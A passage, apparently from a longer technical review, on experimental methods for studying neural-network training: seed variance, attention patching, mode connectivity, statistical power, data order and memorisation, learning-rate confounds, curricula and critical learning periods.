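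They found similar clusters in language models. Training hundreds of these from scratch would have cost too much, so they took a trained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, and continued training it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each proportion of questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, nearly all runs scored close to zero on the test because the models did not answer in the required format. At 10% the scores formed two clusters, and above 20% every run scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. The loss on the training data formed a single cluster. This is weaker evidence about how knowledge or reasoning emerges, because success mostly meant having learned the format and the runs shared most of their starting weights.

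For a grammar task, the researchers trained small models from scratch, with 80 seeds per condition. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules: moving the first auxiliary verb, or moving the main clause's auxiliary. Only the second is correct for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." When the training mixture favoured the correct rule, most six-layer models applied it to new sentences nearly all the time, but some consistently applied the wrong one. Three-layer models followed neither rule consistently, typically applying the correct one about 70% of the time.

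In these experiments, the researchers set the model size and the data mixture, so the results show how each affects the probability of success. For size, Pearl's notation for this probability is P(success | do(size)). The results do not show how successful runs differ internally from failed ones, or when a run's success became likely.

### When a skill appears, and what was missing before

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for that difference inside the Pythia runs. They used four simple tasks, including repeating a sequence, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. For each run, they found the first checkpoint at which the model's top prediction for one particular prompt was correct.

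The timing varied widely between seeds. On the repetition task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. Larger models also tended to succeed earlier. The paper attributes the variation to the starting weights, but the PolyPythias seeds also change the data order, so either could be responsible.

Observation alone showed that, in each run, the probability of the right answer rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart. It also showed that some attention heads developed recognisable patterns in the same interval, such as attending to the previous token.

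Baherwani and colleagues then intervened on saved checkpoints. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded how each head distributed its attention. Then they ran it through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's attention with the later version. After testing each head this way, they replaced the attention of the 16 heads for which the swap had most raised the probability of the right answer. This recovered most of the improvement.

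This patching is causal evidence that, at the earlier checkpoint, the rest of the network could already produce the right answer for this prompt if the attention went to the right places. It does not show that the model needed these patterns to learn the skill, or that forming them sooner would have made the skill appear earlier. The researchers also chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the result, which tends to exaggerate the effect. When they repeated the analysis with different prompts for the repetition task, the important heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for random heads, so the heads that matter are only partly the same across prompts.

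To study learning itself, the researchers used artificial tasks with a known correct attention pattern. In one, the model sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each new bit depends on whether a particular few of the first 16 contain an odd number of ones, so the model has to learn which bits to attend to. Throughout training, they added a bonus to the attention scores for the relevant bits. When each new bit depended on eight of the first 16, an ordinary model had learned almost nothing after 10,000 steps, while a model with the bonus learned the task in under 1,000.

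A second task used rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its neighbours. Longer rows made the initial plateau in the loss much longer, but with the bonus the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

The bonus is a training-time intervention, and it shows that the delay in learning these tasks comes from finding the right attention pattern. A good matched control would add a bonus of the same size to irrelevant cells, to test whether the location matters or whether any sharper attention helps. Baherwani and colleagues did not train a language model with such a bonus. Their artificial patterns depend on fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to use the content of the text to find its target. The patching and the bonus therefore support the same explanation, but they test different claims in different models.

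### Copying a run partway through

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced a branching design to find when runs become different, which comparing finished runs alone does not show. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They then compared the two finished networks.

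Differences between individual weights are hard to interpret, so Frankle and colleagues tested the networks that lie on a straight line between the two. If W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of final weights, these networks have the weights

W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1

At α = 0.5, each weight is the average of its values in the two networks. The error barrier is the highest error along the line minus the average error at its two ends. The researchers called the networks linearly connected if the barrier was below two percentage points.

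A network with one weight w and the loss (w² − 1)² shows what the test detects. The loss is zero at w = 1 and w = −1. If one copy ends at 1 and the other at −1, their average is 0, where the loss is 1. If they end at 0.9 and 1.1, their average is 1 and there is no barrier, because both copies are in the same valley.

When two training runs used different data orders from the start, averaging the weights of the finished networks usually produced a network that did no better than guessing. The exception was the smallest network, trained on handwritten digits, where averaging barely raised the error. When the data orders differed only after an early part of training, averaging no longer raised the error.

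| Network | Task | Share of training after which the copies stayed connected |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Small images (CIFAR-10) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small images (CIFAR-10) | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | 20% |

Copies split off later also have less time to drift apart. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of two networks for a full-length run after the split, restarting the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were almost the same, so the state of the network at the split mattered, not just the training time left.

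The experiment shows that changing the data order after this point no longer moves a network into a different valley, but it does not show that the copies learn the same things. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the design and also measured curvature, or how sharply the loss rises around each point on the line. Curvature barriers remained at some later splits where the loss barriers had disappeared, so copies that look connected when only the loss is measured may still be separated by curvature.

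Different data orders keep disturbing the copies for the rest of training. To test how small a disturbance can make two copies of a network diverge, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, changed one copy slightly and then trained both with exactly the same data order and no other randomness.

At the start of training, changing a single weight of a ResNet-20 was enough to produce a large barrier between the finished networks. After 0.5% of training, the same small changes had much less effect. Halfway through, only changes as large as about 10% of the scale of the starting weights produced a barrier. A slower warm-up and a wider, shallower network made training less sensitive, but did not remove the early effect.

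Networks that have already trained for a long time are usually more robust, but not always. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of MultiBERT checkpoints on two language tasks, copies that started from the final checkpoint, at 2 million steps, diverged from each other more than those that started from step 20,000 or 200,000.

This sensitivity matters for every experiment that intervenes early in training. A penalty or a clamp disturbs the network, so it could push a run into a different valley even if the proposed cause had no effect on the outcome. Two runs from the same seed, one with the intervention and one without, may then differ as much as runs from two different seeds. A matched control run helps, but a single control could also end up somewhere unusual, so the control needs repeats too.

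Branching could also help explain the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found. Researchers could copy a run at several steps, train 20 copies from each step on different data orders, and count how many acquire the skill. If 6 of 20 copies succeed from step 1,000 but all 20 succeed from step 5,000, the change that made success so likely happened between those steps. Researchers could then look for structures that formed in that interval and suppress them to test their role.

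### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose researchers train three runs with an intervention and three without, and every run with it scores higher than every run without it. If the intervention has no effect, all 20 ways of dividing the six scores into two groups of three are equally likely, and only one puts the three highest scores in the intervention group. The one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, which just meets the usual standard for significance. A two-sided test, which allows for an effect in either direction, gives 0.10. These are the lowest p-values six runs can produce in a test that uses only the ranking. With five runs in each group, the same complete separation gives a one-sided p-value of 1/252, or about 0.004.

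Testing for a skill that appears in only some runs takes more seeds. If 30% of ordinary runs acquire the skill, three runs will all miss it with probability 0.7³, or 34%. Three failures therefore don't show that models of this size cannot learn the skill. At the 95% level, they are compatible with any success rate up to 63%, and ten failures out of ten are compatible with rates up to 26%.

The next table covers the case where an intervention works perfectly, so every run with it acquires the skill, while ordinary runs still have a 30% chance. The last column shows the probability that an exact one-sided test gives p ≤ 0.05.

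| Runs in each group | All ordinary runs miss the skill | The experiment detects the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 34% |
| 5 | 17% | 53% |
| 8 | 6% | 94% |
| 10 | 3% | 99% |

With three runs per group, researchers would fail about two times in three to detect even an intervention that raised the success rate from 30% to 100%. If the intervention only doubled the rate to 60%, they would need around 35 to 40 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

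A single unstable run can also hide a real effect or create the appearance of one. If one run in five has problems like those of the two PolyPythias outliers, an experiment with six runs has a 74% chance of including at least one such run.

Researchers can sometimes reduce the number of runs by pairing them, using each seed once with the intervention and once without. This removes differences due to the seed only if the paired runs stay similar, so it should help more with late interventions than with early ones. Pairing is also limited in small samples. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether a short period of training on artificial data makes skills appear earlier in language models, using four seeds with and without the extra training. Even if the run with extra training did better in all four pairs, a test that counts only which run did better would give a p-value of 1/16, about 0.06.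 They caution that four seeds are too few for firm conclusions.

Branches from a shared checkpoint take less compute than complete runs, but they do not replace runs with new seeds. With twenty copies made halfway through one run, researchers can measure precisely how an intervention affects the rest of that run. But the copies share the first half of their training, so they count as one run when testing a claim about models of that kind.

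## Changing the order of the data: do models remember best what they saw last?

Comparing seeds shows how much the data order matters overall, but not whether a model remembers a particular text better when it comes earlier or later. If models remember best what they saw last, developers could put private or copyrighted text early in training and save their best text for the end.

### A first test that found nothing

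Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on the Pythia models, whose exact data order is public. They expected a model to memorise more of the text it saw later in training, because it has had less time to integrate that text into its general representation of language.

Biderman and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. They then counted the memorised sequences in each batch of 512. If memorised sequences are spread evenly through training, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant rate. The counts fit this distribution very well, and the researchers concluded that order has little effect on memorisation. They warned developers that moving a text to the beginning or end of training would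 not keep a model from memorising it.

But the test was poor at detecting a gradual trend, because it compared the overall spread of the counts with a Poisson distribution and ignored which batch each count came from. Suppose memorisation rises by 22% over training, with the average count increasing steadily from 4.5 per batch to 5.5. The pooled counts would then have a standard deviation of 2.25, barely different from the 2.24 expected at a constant rate of 5.

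The test also missed any improvement too small to make the model reproduce all 32 tokens. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues point out in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) that most verbatim memorisation involves text that occurs many times in the data. Such text has no single place in the order. The Pythia researchers got the same result with models trained on a deduplicated dataset, but training went through about half of that data twice.

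### Difference-in-differences

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, did find an effect of order in the Pythia models. They define memorisation as the causal effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that text. To measure it, they need to know how well the same model would have predicted the text without training on it, which nobody can observe. They estimate this from texts held out of training, using a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences:

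effect = [Y(trained, after) − Y(trained, before)] − [Y(held out, after) − Y(held out, before)]

Y is the average log-likelihood of a group of texts. A text's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole text, so a higher value means a lower loss. "Before" is the last checkpoint before the model trains on the first group. "After" can be any later checkpoint, so the researchers can follow the effect as it fades.

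Here is an invented example with texts of 2,048 tokens.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts the model trained on | −5,000 | −4,960 | +40 |
| Held-out texts | −5,050 | −5,025 | +25 |

The effect is 40 − 25 = 15 nats. Comparing the two groups only after training would give a difference of 65 nats, but 50 of those were there before the model saw either group. Spread over 2,048 tokens, 15 nats raises the probability of each token by about 0.7%. This would rarely change which token the model ranks first, so a test of exact reproduction would probably not detect the effect.

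The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the first group, the model would have improved on it by as much as it did on the held-out group. One group can be harder than the other, as in the example, as long as the gap would have stayed the same without that training. The assumption would fail if the held-out texts contained more code and the model was improving quickly at code. Random shuffling makes such a mismatch unlikely when both groups come from the same pool. Duplicates can also distort the estimate, because training on a copy in a later batch may improve the model's score on the earlier one. Lesci and colleagues therefore used the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data and studied only the first pass through it. They also had to assume that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

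The researchers scored 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts at 96 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart. They put the training texts that the model saw between the same two checkpoints into one group of 100.

The immediate effect of training on a text was largest early in the run and shrank along with the learning rate. Each text's effect then faded, levelling off on average after about 25,000 steps. By the end of the first pass, many groups of texts no longer had a statistically significant effect. The early texts had lost more of their effect, so it was strongest for the groups seen last.

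Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. The 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting effect. The pattern over training was otherwise similar enough that results from the 410-million-parameter model could predict those from the 12-billion-parameter model.

### Shuffling as a randomised experiment

Shuffling the data is much closer to random assignment in a drug trial than changing the seed is. It gives every text a random position within a single run, regardless of the text's topic or difficulty. If the finished model consistently predicts later texts better, the only explanation other than chance is their position.

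Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test whether one model derives from another. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has written over, with traces of the old text still showing. Their basic test has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of the original model's training texts and note when it saw each one.
2. Measure the log-likelihood that the suspect model gives to each text.
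3. Calculate the rank correlation between likelihood and position, which is positive if later texts tend to have higher likelihoods.
4. Shuffle the positions many times and see how often chance alone produces a correlation at least as large.

The last step gives the p-value, though for rank correlations a formula can give it without any shuffling. The p-value is valid whatever the texts are about, because the original shuffle was random.

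The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, position accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ranks. But the researchers could use up to a million texts, and a rank correlation ρ across n texts is about ρ√n standard errors from zero. With 10,000 texts, a correlation of 0.01 is one standard error from zero, which could easily happen by chance. With a million texts, the same correlation is ten standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²³. The first Pythia test had no comparable way to combine weak evidence from ordinary texts.

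Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. As a control, they compared two Pythia models of the same size trained on similar data in different orders. The model trained in the order being tested showed a clear correlation, and the other showed almost none.

The test also revealed a probable documentation error. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model labelled as trained on deduplicated data matched the order of the non-deduplicated data, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. A researcher who relied on the label would pair the model's checkpoints with the wrong texts.

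Traces of the order can last a long time. One OLMo model still showed a correlation with the order of its first pass after training on another 544 billion tokens, and a second after another 2.3 trillion. Lesci and colleagues may therefore have found no significant effect for early texts because the effect was too small to detect in groups of 100 texts.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues now regard the original hypothesis as confirmed. (Biderman also led the Pythia project.) But they add that memorisation depends on more than repetition and recency, citing evidence that models absorb text most readily about 10 to 20% of the way through training.

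Some texts are also hard to overwrite. Eichin and colleagues compared memorised sequences that occur more than five times in Pythia's training data with those that occur at most five times. At each checkpoint, they simulated a training update and measured whether it improved or worsened the model's predictions of these sequences. Updates from other data tended to worsen predictions of the frequent sequences, which may be why the model needs to see them repeatedly. On average, those updates hardly affected predictions of the rare ones, so a model could retain such a text even if it came early in training.

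The same study found that much memorisation appears very early. The model's loss on the rare sequences separated from its loss on comparable unmemorised ones at about step 1,000 of 143,000. The model could have seen only a few of the rare sequences by then, so many of them were probably easier to predict from the start. The study used only 32 sequences in each category, so it is hard to tell how general these results are.

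### Inserting chosen texts at chosen steps

Researchers can write their own texts and insert them into the training data, which gives them more direct control over when and how often the model sees each text. A made-up fact or a random string has no accidental copies elsewhere in the data.

Researchers can also alter existing text from a certain step onwards. In the Pythia project, Biderman and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint 7% before the end, with the same data in the same order but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced gender bias on their tests, which shows that a late change in the data can alter a model's behaviour. They did not make the same change for an equally long stretch early in training, so the experiment doesn't show that late changes have more effect than early ones.

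A full pretraining run for each such question would be very expensive, so Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, put ten experiments into one run. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo model on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of them. The original model, which saw the same data in the same order apart from these changes, served as the control.

In one experiment, researchers inserted the answers to benchmark questions into the training data. Four repetitions raised accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19. In another, an algorithm tested the model on some invented facts every 1,000 steps and used the results to adjust how often those facts appeared in the data. The finished model answered 25% of questions about them correctly.

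Two of the experiments tested recency. In the first, the likelihood that the model assigned to a batch jumped just after it trained on that batch, and much of the gain then disappeared. In the second, the researchers watermarked certain training texts by adding a pattern of random noise to the model's internal representation of them. Watermarks added later in training were easier to detect in the finished model.

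Experiments that share a training run may interfere with one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call them independent if the distribution of each experiment's outcome doesn't depend on which of the others are present. Checking this fully would be impractical. With ten experiments, each one can run alongside 512 different combinations of the other nine.

The researchers used a test that took less compute. Starting from a checkpoint of the original model, they trained briefly on a mixture in which about 1% of the data came from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment, then once with the data from all of them together. They found no significant interference between experiments. The test could detect interference where they expected it. When they inserted answers to one science benchmark into the training data, accuracy on a harder version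 of the benchmark rose by 6.2 points.

This is reassuring for small, unrelated changes to the data. But a brief continuation may miss interference that builds up over a full run, and testing pairs can miss effects that appear only when three or more experiments are combined. The test was also unsuitable for one of the ten experiments, which studied verbatim memorisation. Bordt and Pawelczyk caution against combining experiments that target similar behaviour or change much of the data. HAPAX would need its own run because it removed almost a third of the tokens from the loss.

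### Position also sets the learning rate

Randomizing the data order still leaves one confound, the learning rate. In most runs it changes over time, so moving a text to a later step changes both how much training follows it and how large an update the model makes on it. Lesci and colleagues suggest that this explains their results, because a high learning rate early on makes the model learn a text strongly but also overwrite it quickly, while a low rate near the end preserves what the model has just learned.

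The two effects can be separated in a formula for AdamW, the optimizer behind most language models. AdamW shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so the final weights are a weighted sum of all the updates. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, give the weight of update i as

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × ... × (1 − η_Tλ)

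where ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, λ is the strength of the weight decay and T is the last step. The first factor is the size of the update, and the others give the share that survives later shrinking.

We can compare a 20-step run in which ηλ stays at 0.1 with one in which it falls from 0.1 to 0.001 after step 14.

| Learning rate | Weight of update 14 | Weight of update 20 |
|---|---|---|
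| Constant | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| Falls after step 14 | 0.099 | 0.001 |

When the learning rate is constant, the last update counts most. In the run where the rate drops, update 14 counts about 100 times as much as the last one, so a simple rule that later updates count more would be badly wrong for that run.

Bergsma and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They measured the loss of a trained 610-million-parameter model on its training batches, in the order it had seen them. The learning rate had dropped to 1% of its peak 70% of the way through training. The loss was lowest on batches from just before the drop and higher on later ones.

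They then tested whether this was also the best place for useful data. They trained ten models on the same learning-rate schedule, each with the same 5 billion tokens of a code-rich mixture in a different tenth of the run, so the comparison shows the effect of moving the data. The model that received the mixture where the first model's loss had been lowest was best at predicting new code. The same held for two schedules with a gradual decline, though the best position moved when the schedule changed.

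The formula does not account for later changes in the rest of the network, which can make an early update lose its value even if it survives in the parameters. To predict the curves well, Bergsma and colleagues had to combine the formula's weights with a factor that favours later steps, so some recency effect remains after allowing for the learning rate.

*Straight to Zero* (2025) gives similar evidence. Models trained with a constant learning rate, or one that fell to a tenth of its peak, fitted the last data they saw especially closely. When the rate fell to zero, the best-fitted batches came slightly before the end of training.

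### Varying the order and the learning rate separately

A curriculum is a deliberate ordering of the training data, such as from low to high quality. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, tested whether its benefit depends on the learning rate. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by a quality score, under several learning-rate schedules. They mainly measured loss on new high-quality text, which reflects how much the model learned from such data rather than whether it memorised particular passages.

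With a constant learning rate, putting the best data last clearly beat shuffling. The advantage shrank when the learning rate declined over more of training, and when it ended at a lower value. In the experiments' standard setting, the rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001, so by the end, when the model saw the best data, its steps were about 300 times smaller than at the peak.

Researchers lower the learning rate, though, to reduce random noise in the final weights. Luo and colleagues found that the curriculum kept its advantage when they kept the rate high and averaged the last few checkpoints instead. This supports their explanation, since averaging reduces the noise without shrinking the updates from the best data. Combining averaging with a milder decline in the rate raised average benchmark accuracy by 1.64 percentage points over shuffled data with a standard schedule.

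A larger set of experiments found that the learning rate can reverse which order is best. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 training runs. The main runs started with a 630-million-parameter model that had trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, and trained it on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. The mathematics either came all at the end, on its own, or started earlier, mixed with web text.

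| Learning rate during the continuation | Placement with the lowest loss on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Falls throughout | Earlier, mixed with web text |
| Constant | At the end, unmixed |
| Falls only once the mathematics begins | At the end, unmixed |

Mixing helps when the learning rate falls throughout the run because the model sees some of the mathematics earlier, while the rate is higher. If mathematics makes up 10% of the tokens and comes at the end, it fills the last tenth of the run when unmixed and the last fifth when mixed half and half with other data. A learning rate that falls in a straight line to zero averages 5% of its peak over the last tenth and 10% over the last fifth. Mixing therefore doubles the average learning rate on mathematics, with the same number of mathematical tokens.

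Models did best when the learning rate stayed high after the mathematics data began and fell only near the end. This was true in all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing of the decline, including some with a different architecture and some with code in place of mathematics. The best results came when the decline took up the last 10 to 40% of the period that contained the mathematics or code.

A smaller test in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) had a consistent result. Adding more curated data in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then. With a cosine schedule, the rate was already low by that point, and the extra data made the average score slightly worse.

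Some benefits of a curriculum might come from sorting the data in either direction. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested this by reversing one of their curricula, which sorted text by its variety of verbs. The reversed order lost much of the gain in accuracy, so the direction mattered. Most curriculum experiments could use such a control.

Order can also change which of two correct answers a model gives without changing how often it is correct. In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026), researchers trained models on the same problems written in two incompatible conventions, both correct. They compared ten orders, first with a constant learning rate and then with a falling one. With the constant rate, order strongly affected which convention the model used, and the effect was larger when the two conventions were more separated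 in the data. A falling rate weakened this effect. When the researchers counted answers in either convention as correct, the effect of order disappeared.

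## Changing training for a limited time: blurred images and class-selective neurons

Reordering the data changes when a network sees each text. Researchers can study the timing of almost anything else in training by changing it for a limited time, or window. They make the change at step a, restore normal training at step b, and measure what effect remains at the end of training. The researchers who penalised grammatical attention in BERT used this design when they lifted the penalty partway through a run.

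### What a window can show

A change that lasts for a whole training run may disrupt something the network had to learn at a particular stage, and it may also impair the finished network directly. A network trained only on blurred photographs will do badly on sharp ones, but we can't tell from its poor score whether any stage of training mattered more than another. If training then switches to sharp photographs for long enough, the direct effect should disappear, and any remaining damage comes from the earlier training on blurred ones.

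Let A₀ be the final accuracy of a normal run, and A(a, b) the final accuracy of a run with the change between epochs a and b, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The lasting damage is

D(a, b) = A₀ − A(a, b)

Researchers vary the two ends in different ways:

- Start at epoch 0 and vary b, to see how soon normal training has to return.
- Vary a and never lift the change, to see whether a late start still has an effect.
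- Keep the length b − a fixed and slide the window through training, to see when the network is most sensitive.

Only the sliding window separates the effect of timing from that of duration. Blur that lasts until epoch 60 could do more harm than blur that lasts until epoch 40 because the network is especially sensitive to blur between those epochs, or because the blur lasts longer.

### Blurred images

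In humans and other animals, some sensory problems do permanent damage only if they occur early in life, during what biologists call a critical period. A child with a cataract, for instance, may never regain normal sight in that eye if surgery comes too late. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether neural networks also have critical periods.

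They trained networks to sort small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. After a chosen number of epochs, they switched to the original images and trained for another 160 epochs, so every network trained on as many sharp images as the control.

If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate, with up to three times as many errors as the control. Achille and colleagues then moved a 40-epoch window of blur through training. The blur did the most harm when it started at about epoch 30, while accuracy in normal training was still rising quickly, and little or none when it started much later. A window this long can locate the most sensitive period only roughly. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) similarly criticizes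 earlier work for showing that critical periods occur early in training without identifying the epoch.

Other changes to early training did much less damage.

| Early training on | Lasting damage |
|---|---|
| Blurred images | Severe |
| Random noise in place of the images | Milder |
| Images turned upside down | Almost none |
| Images with the class labels swapped around | Almost none |

Noise does less harm than blurred photographs, even though the photographs contain some information. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns from blurred images that photographs have no fine detail, while it learns nothing about photographs from noise. The network's first layer normally learns some filters that respond to fine detail. After a long period of blur it had only smooth filters, and it did not learn the others when the sharp images returned.

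Early training can do lasting damage even when every image is sharp. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with similar results and also started some networks on only 1,000 of the normal images. These networks were still less accurate after 160 epochs on the full set, and they lost more accuracy than the networks started on blurred images. They had presumably overfitted the small set, so learning something false about fine detail cannot be the only cause of such damage.

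### What else changes with the window

The learning rate is the most serious alternative explanation. In the main blur experiment, it fell by 3% every epoch, so it was at 30% of its starting value after 40 epochs of blur and at 5% after 100. Networks with a long period of blur still trained on sharp images for 160 epochs, but with much smaller steps than the control. The same problem complicates experiments on data order.

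Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate and still found a critical period, though a longer one, so the damage doesn't require a falling rate. But they held the rate at 0.001. The main experiment started at 0.05 and would have reached 0.001 only after about 128 epochs. The control therefore doesn't show whether a network could recover at a high rate.

Pawlak tested this by resetting the learning rate to its starting value when training switched to sharp images. The network then trained for the same 160 epochs, at the same rates, as a new network. This almost closed the gap in accuracy, and closed it completely for networks that had started on 1,000 images. Recovery improved as the new rate increased. The early blur therefore does affect the weights, but "permanent" is too strong a word for the damage, most of which lasts only because later steps are too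 small to undo it.

A window can also shorten normal training. The blur experiment avoids this by fixing the sharp-image training at 160 epochs, but this makes the whole run longer. The sudden switch at the end of the window might also disrupt the network. The runs with upside-down images and swapped labels are a good control for this, because they switched just as abruptly, on the same timetable and at the same learning rates, and they recovered. So neither the switch nor the small later steps are enough to cause lasting damage by themselves, and the network must also have learned something that is hard to undo. Fading the blur out gradually would test the effect of the sudden switch more directly.

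### How early learning can shut out later learning

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the effect in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. The networks only multiply and add, and have two pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs are added together. The researchers temporarily stopped one pathway from learning, keeping the learning rate constant throughout. When they did this early in training, the other pathway learned everything, but when they did it late, the two pathways shared the learning as usual.

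A version with four weights shows why. Suppose each pathway multiplies its input by two equal weights, a and a in one and b and b in the other, and the total a² + b² should be 1. Following the gradient, the weights grow at the rates

da/dt = a(1 − a² − b²) and db/dt = b(1 − a² − b²)

If a and b both start at 0.1, they grow together until each pathway contributes 0.5. If we instead freeze b until a reaches 0.9, both weights then grow by the same percentage, so a stays nine times as large as b and the first pathway ends up contributing 99% of the total. Freezing b after both pathways have finished learning has no effect, because the error is zero and so is the gradient. With three weights in each pathway, freezing b until the first pathway contributes the same 0.81 leaves the second with about 0.1% of the total. This fits Kleinman and colleagues' finding that deeper networks are more sensitive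 to early interruptions.

In this model the network still gives the right answer and the interruption changes only which pathway produces it, so the model is closer to covering one eye than to blurring every image. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) likewise attributes the result to competition with a deliberately impaired half of the network and distinguishes it from a whole network losing its ability to learn. In a second setting, however, Kleinman and colleagues found that a network first trained on one task did worse at filling in missing data in another.

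### Regularisation early or late

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, used windows to study weight decay and data augmentation, two standard ways to help a network do well on new data. Data augmentation here meant randomly cropping and mirroring the training images. Most runs lasted 200 epochs, with five runs per condition.

Switching off either method after about 100 epochs did not reduce accuracy. But when the researchers started weight decay only after the first 50 epochs, the error rate rose from 5% to 7%, about as high as when they never used it. They also tried applying weight decay only during a 50-epoch window. The last column, calculated from their schedule, gives the share of the run's total learning rate that fell within each window.

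| Weight decay only in epochs | Gain in accuracy over none | Share of total learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 1.92 points | 78% |
| 25 to 75 | 1.39 points | 37% |
| 50 to 100 | 0.24 points | 17% |

The falling learning rate is a problem here as well, because weight decay shrinks the weights at each update in proportion to the learning rate. Late weight decay was therefore much weaker than early weight decay at the same setting, though it still changed the size of the weights considerably. Golatkar and colleagues found similar results with a learning rate that fell in a few large steps. Their test with a constant rate was inconclusive, because those networks made almost twice as many errors as usual.

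Data augmentation worked about equally well in any 50-epoch window. The learning rate fell in the same way, but timing mattered less, so a falling rate does not make every early change more important than a late one. Golatkar and colleagues gave the latest windows 50 extra epochs of training, which answers the objection that those networks had too little time to settle.

### The Fisher information explanation

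Achille and colleagues explain critical periods through Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's predictions depend on its exact weights. They track its total across the network:

tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖²

Here x is a training image, y is a label drawn at random from the network's own predictions, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. In normal training the total rose quickly and then fell while accuracy was still improving. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell at similar times. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network forms its strong connections during the rise and cannot rearrange them afterwards.

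This is an observation about two curves that each have a single early peak, matched by a formula with three adjustable numbers. The researchers changed the images and measured the effect on Fisher information, but they never intervened on Fisher information directly. Their measurements of separate layers add some support. After long training on blurred images, the top layers held more of the information and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped, which did not happen with upside-down images. But this pattern could be a symptom of the damage instead of its cause.

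The two sets of experiments also disagree about whether more Fisher information goes with better or worse performance. In the blur experiments, damaged networks had more Fisher information than normal ones. Golatkar and colleagues found that a higher peak went with better final accuracy (a correlation of 0.92). They suggest that both too much and too little may be harmful, which could be true but makes the explanation harder to test.

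In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) intervened by adding a penalty on Fisher information to the loss. They trained image classifiers with a learning rate 10 to 30 times too low, which normally leads to high Fisher information and poor accuracy on new images. For a small network on CIFAR-10, the low rate had reduced accuracy from 76.9% to 71.3%, and the penalty raised it to 79.7%. Delaying the penalty briefly sometimes helped, but after a long delay the networks did not recover the lost accuracy.

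This is good evidence that limiting Fisher information, or something close to it, early in training can improve the final result. A penalty on gradients for completely random labels did just as well (79.8%), though the two penalties are almost the same early in training, when predictions are nearly random. But Jastrzębski and colleagues did not blur any images, so they did not test the explanation of critical periods. Researchers could test it by using the penalty to delay the peak in Fisher information and then sliding a window of blur through training again. If the explanation is right, the sensitive stage should move with the peak.

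### Neurons that respond to one class

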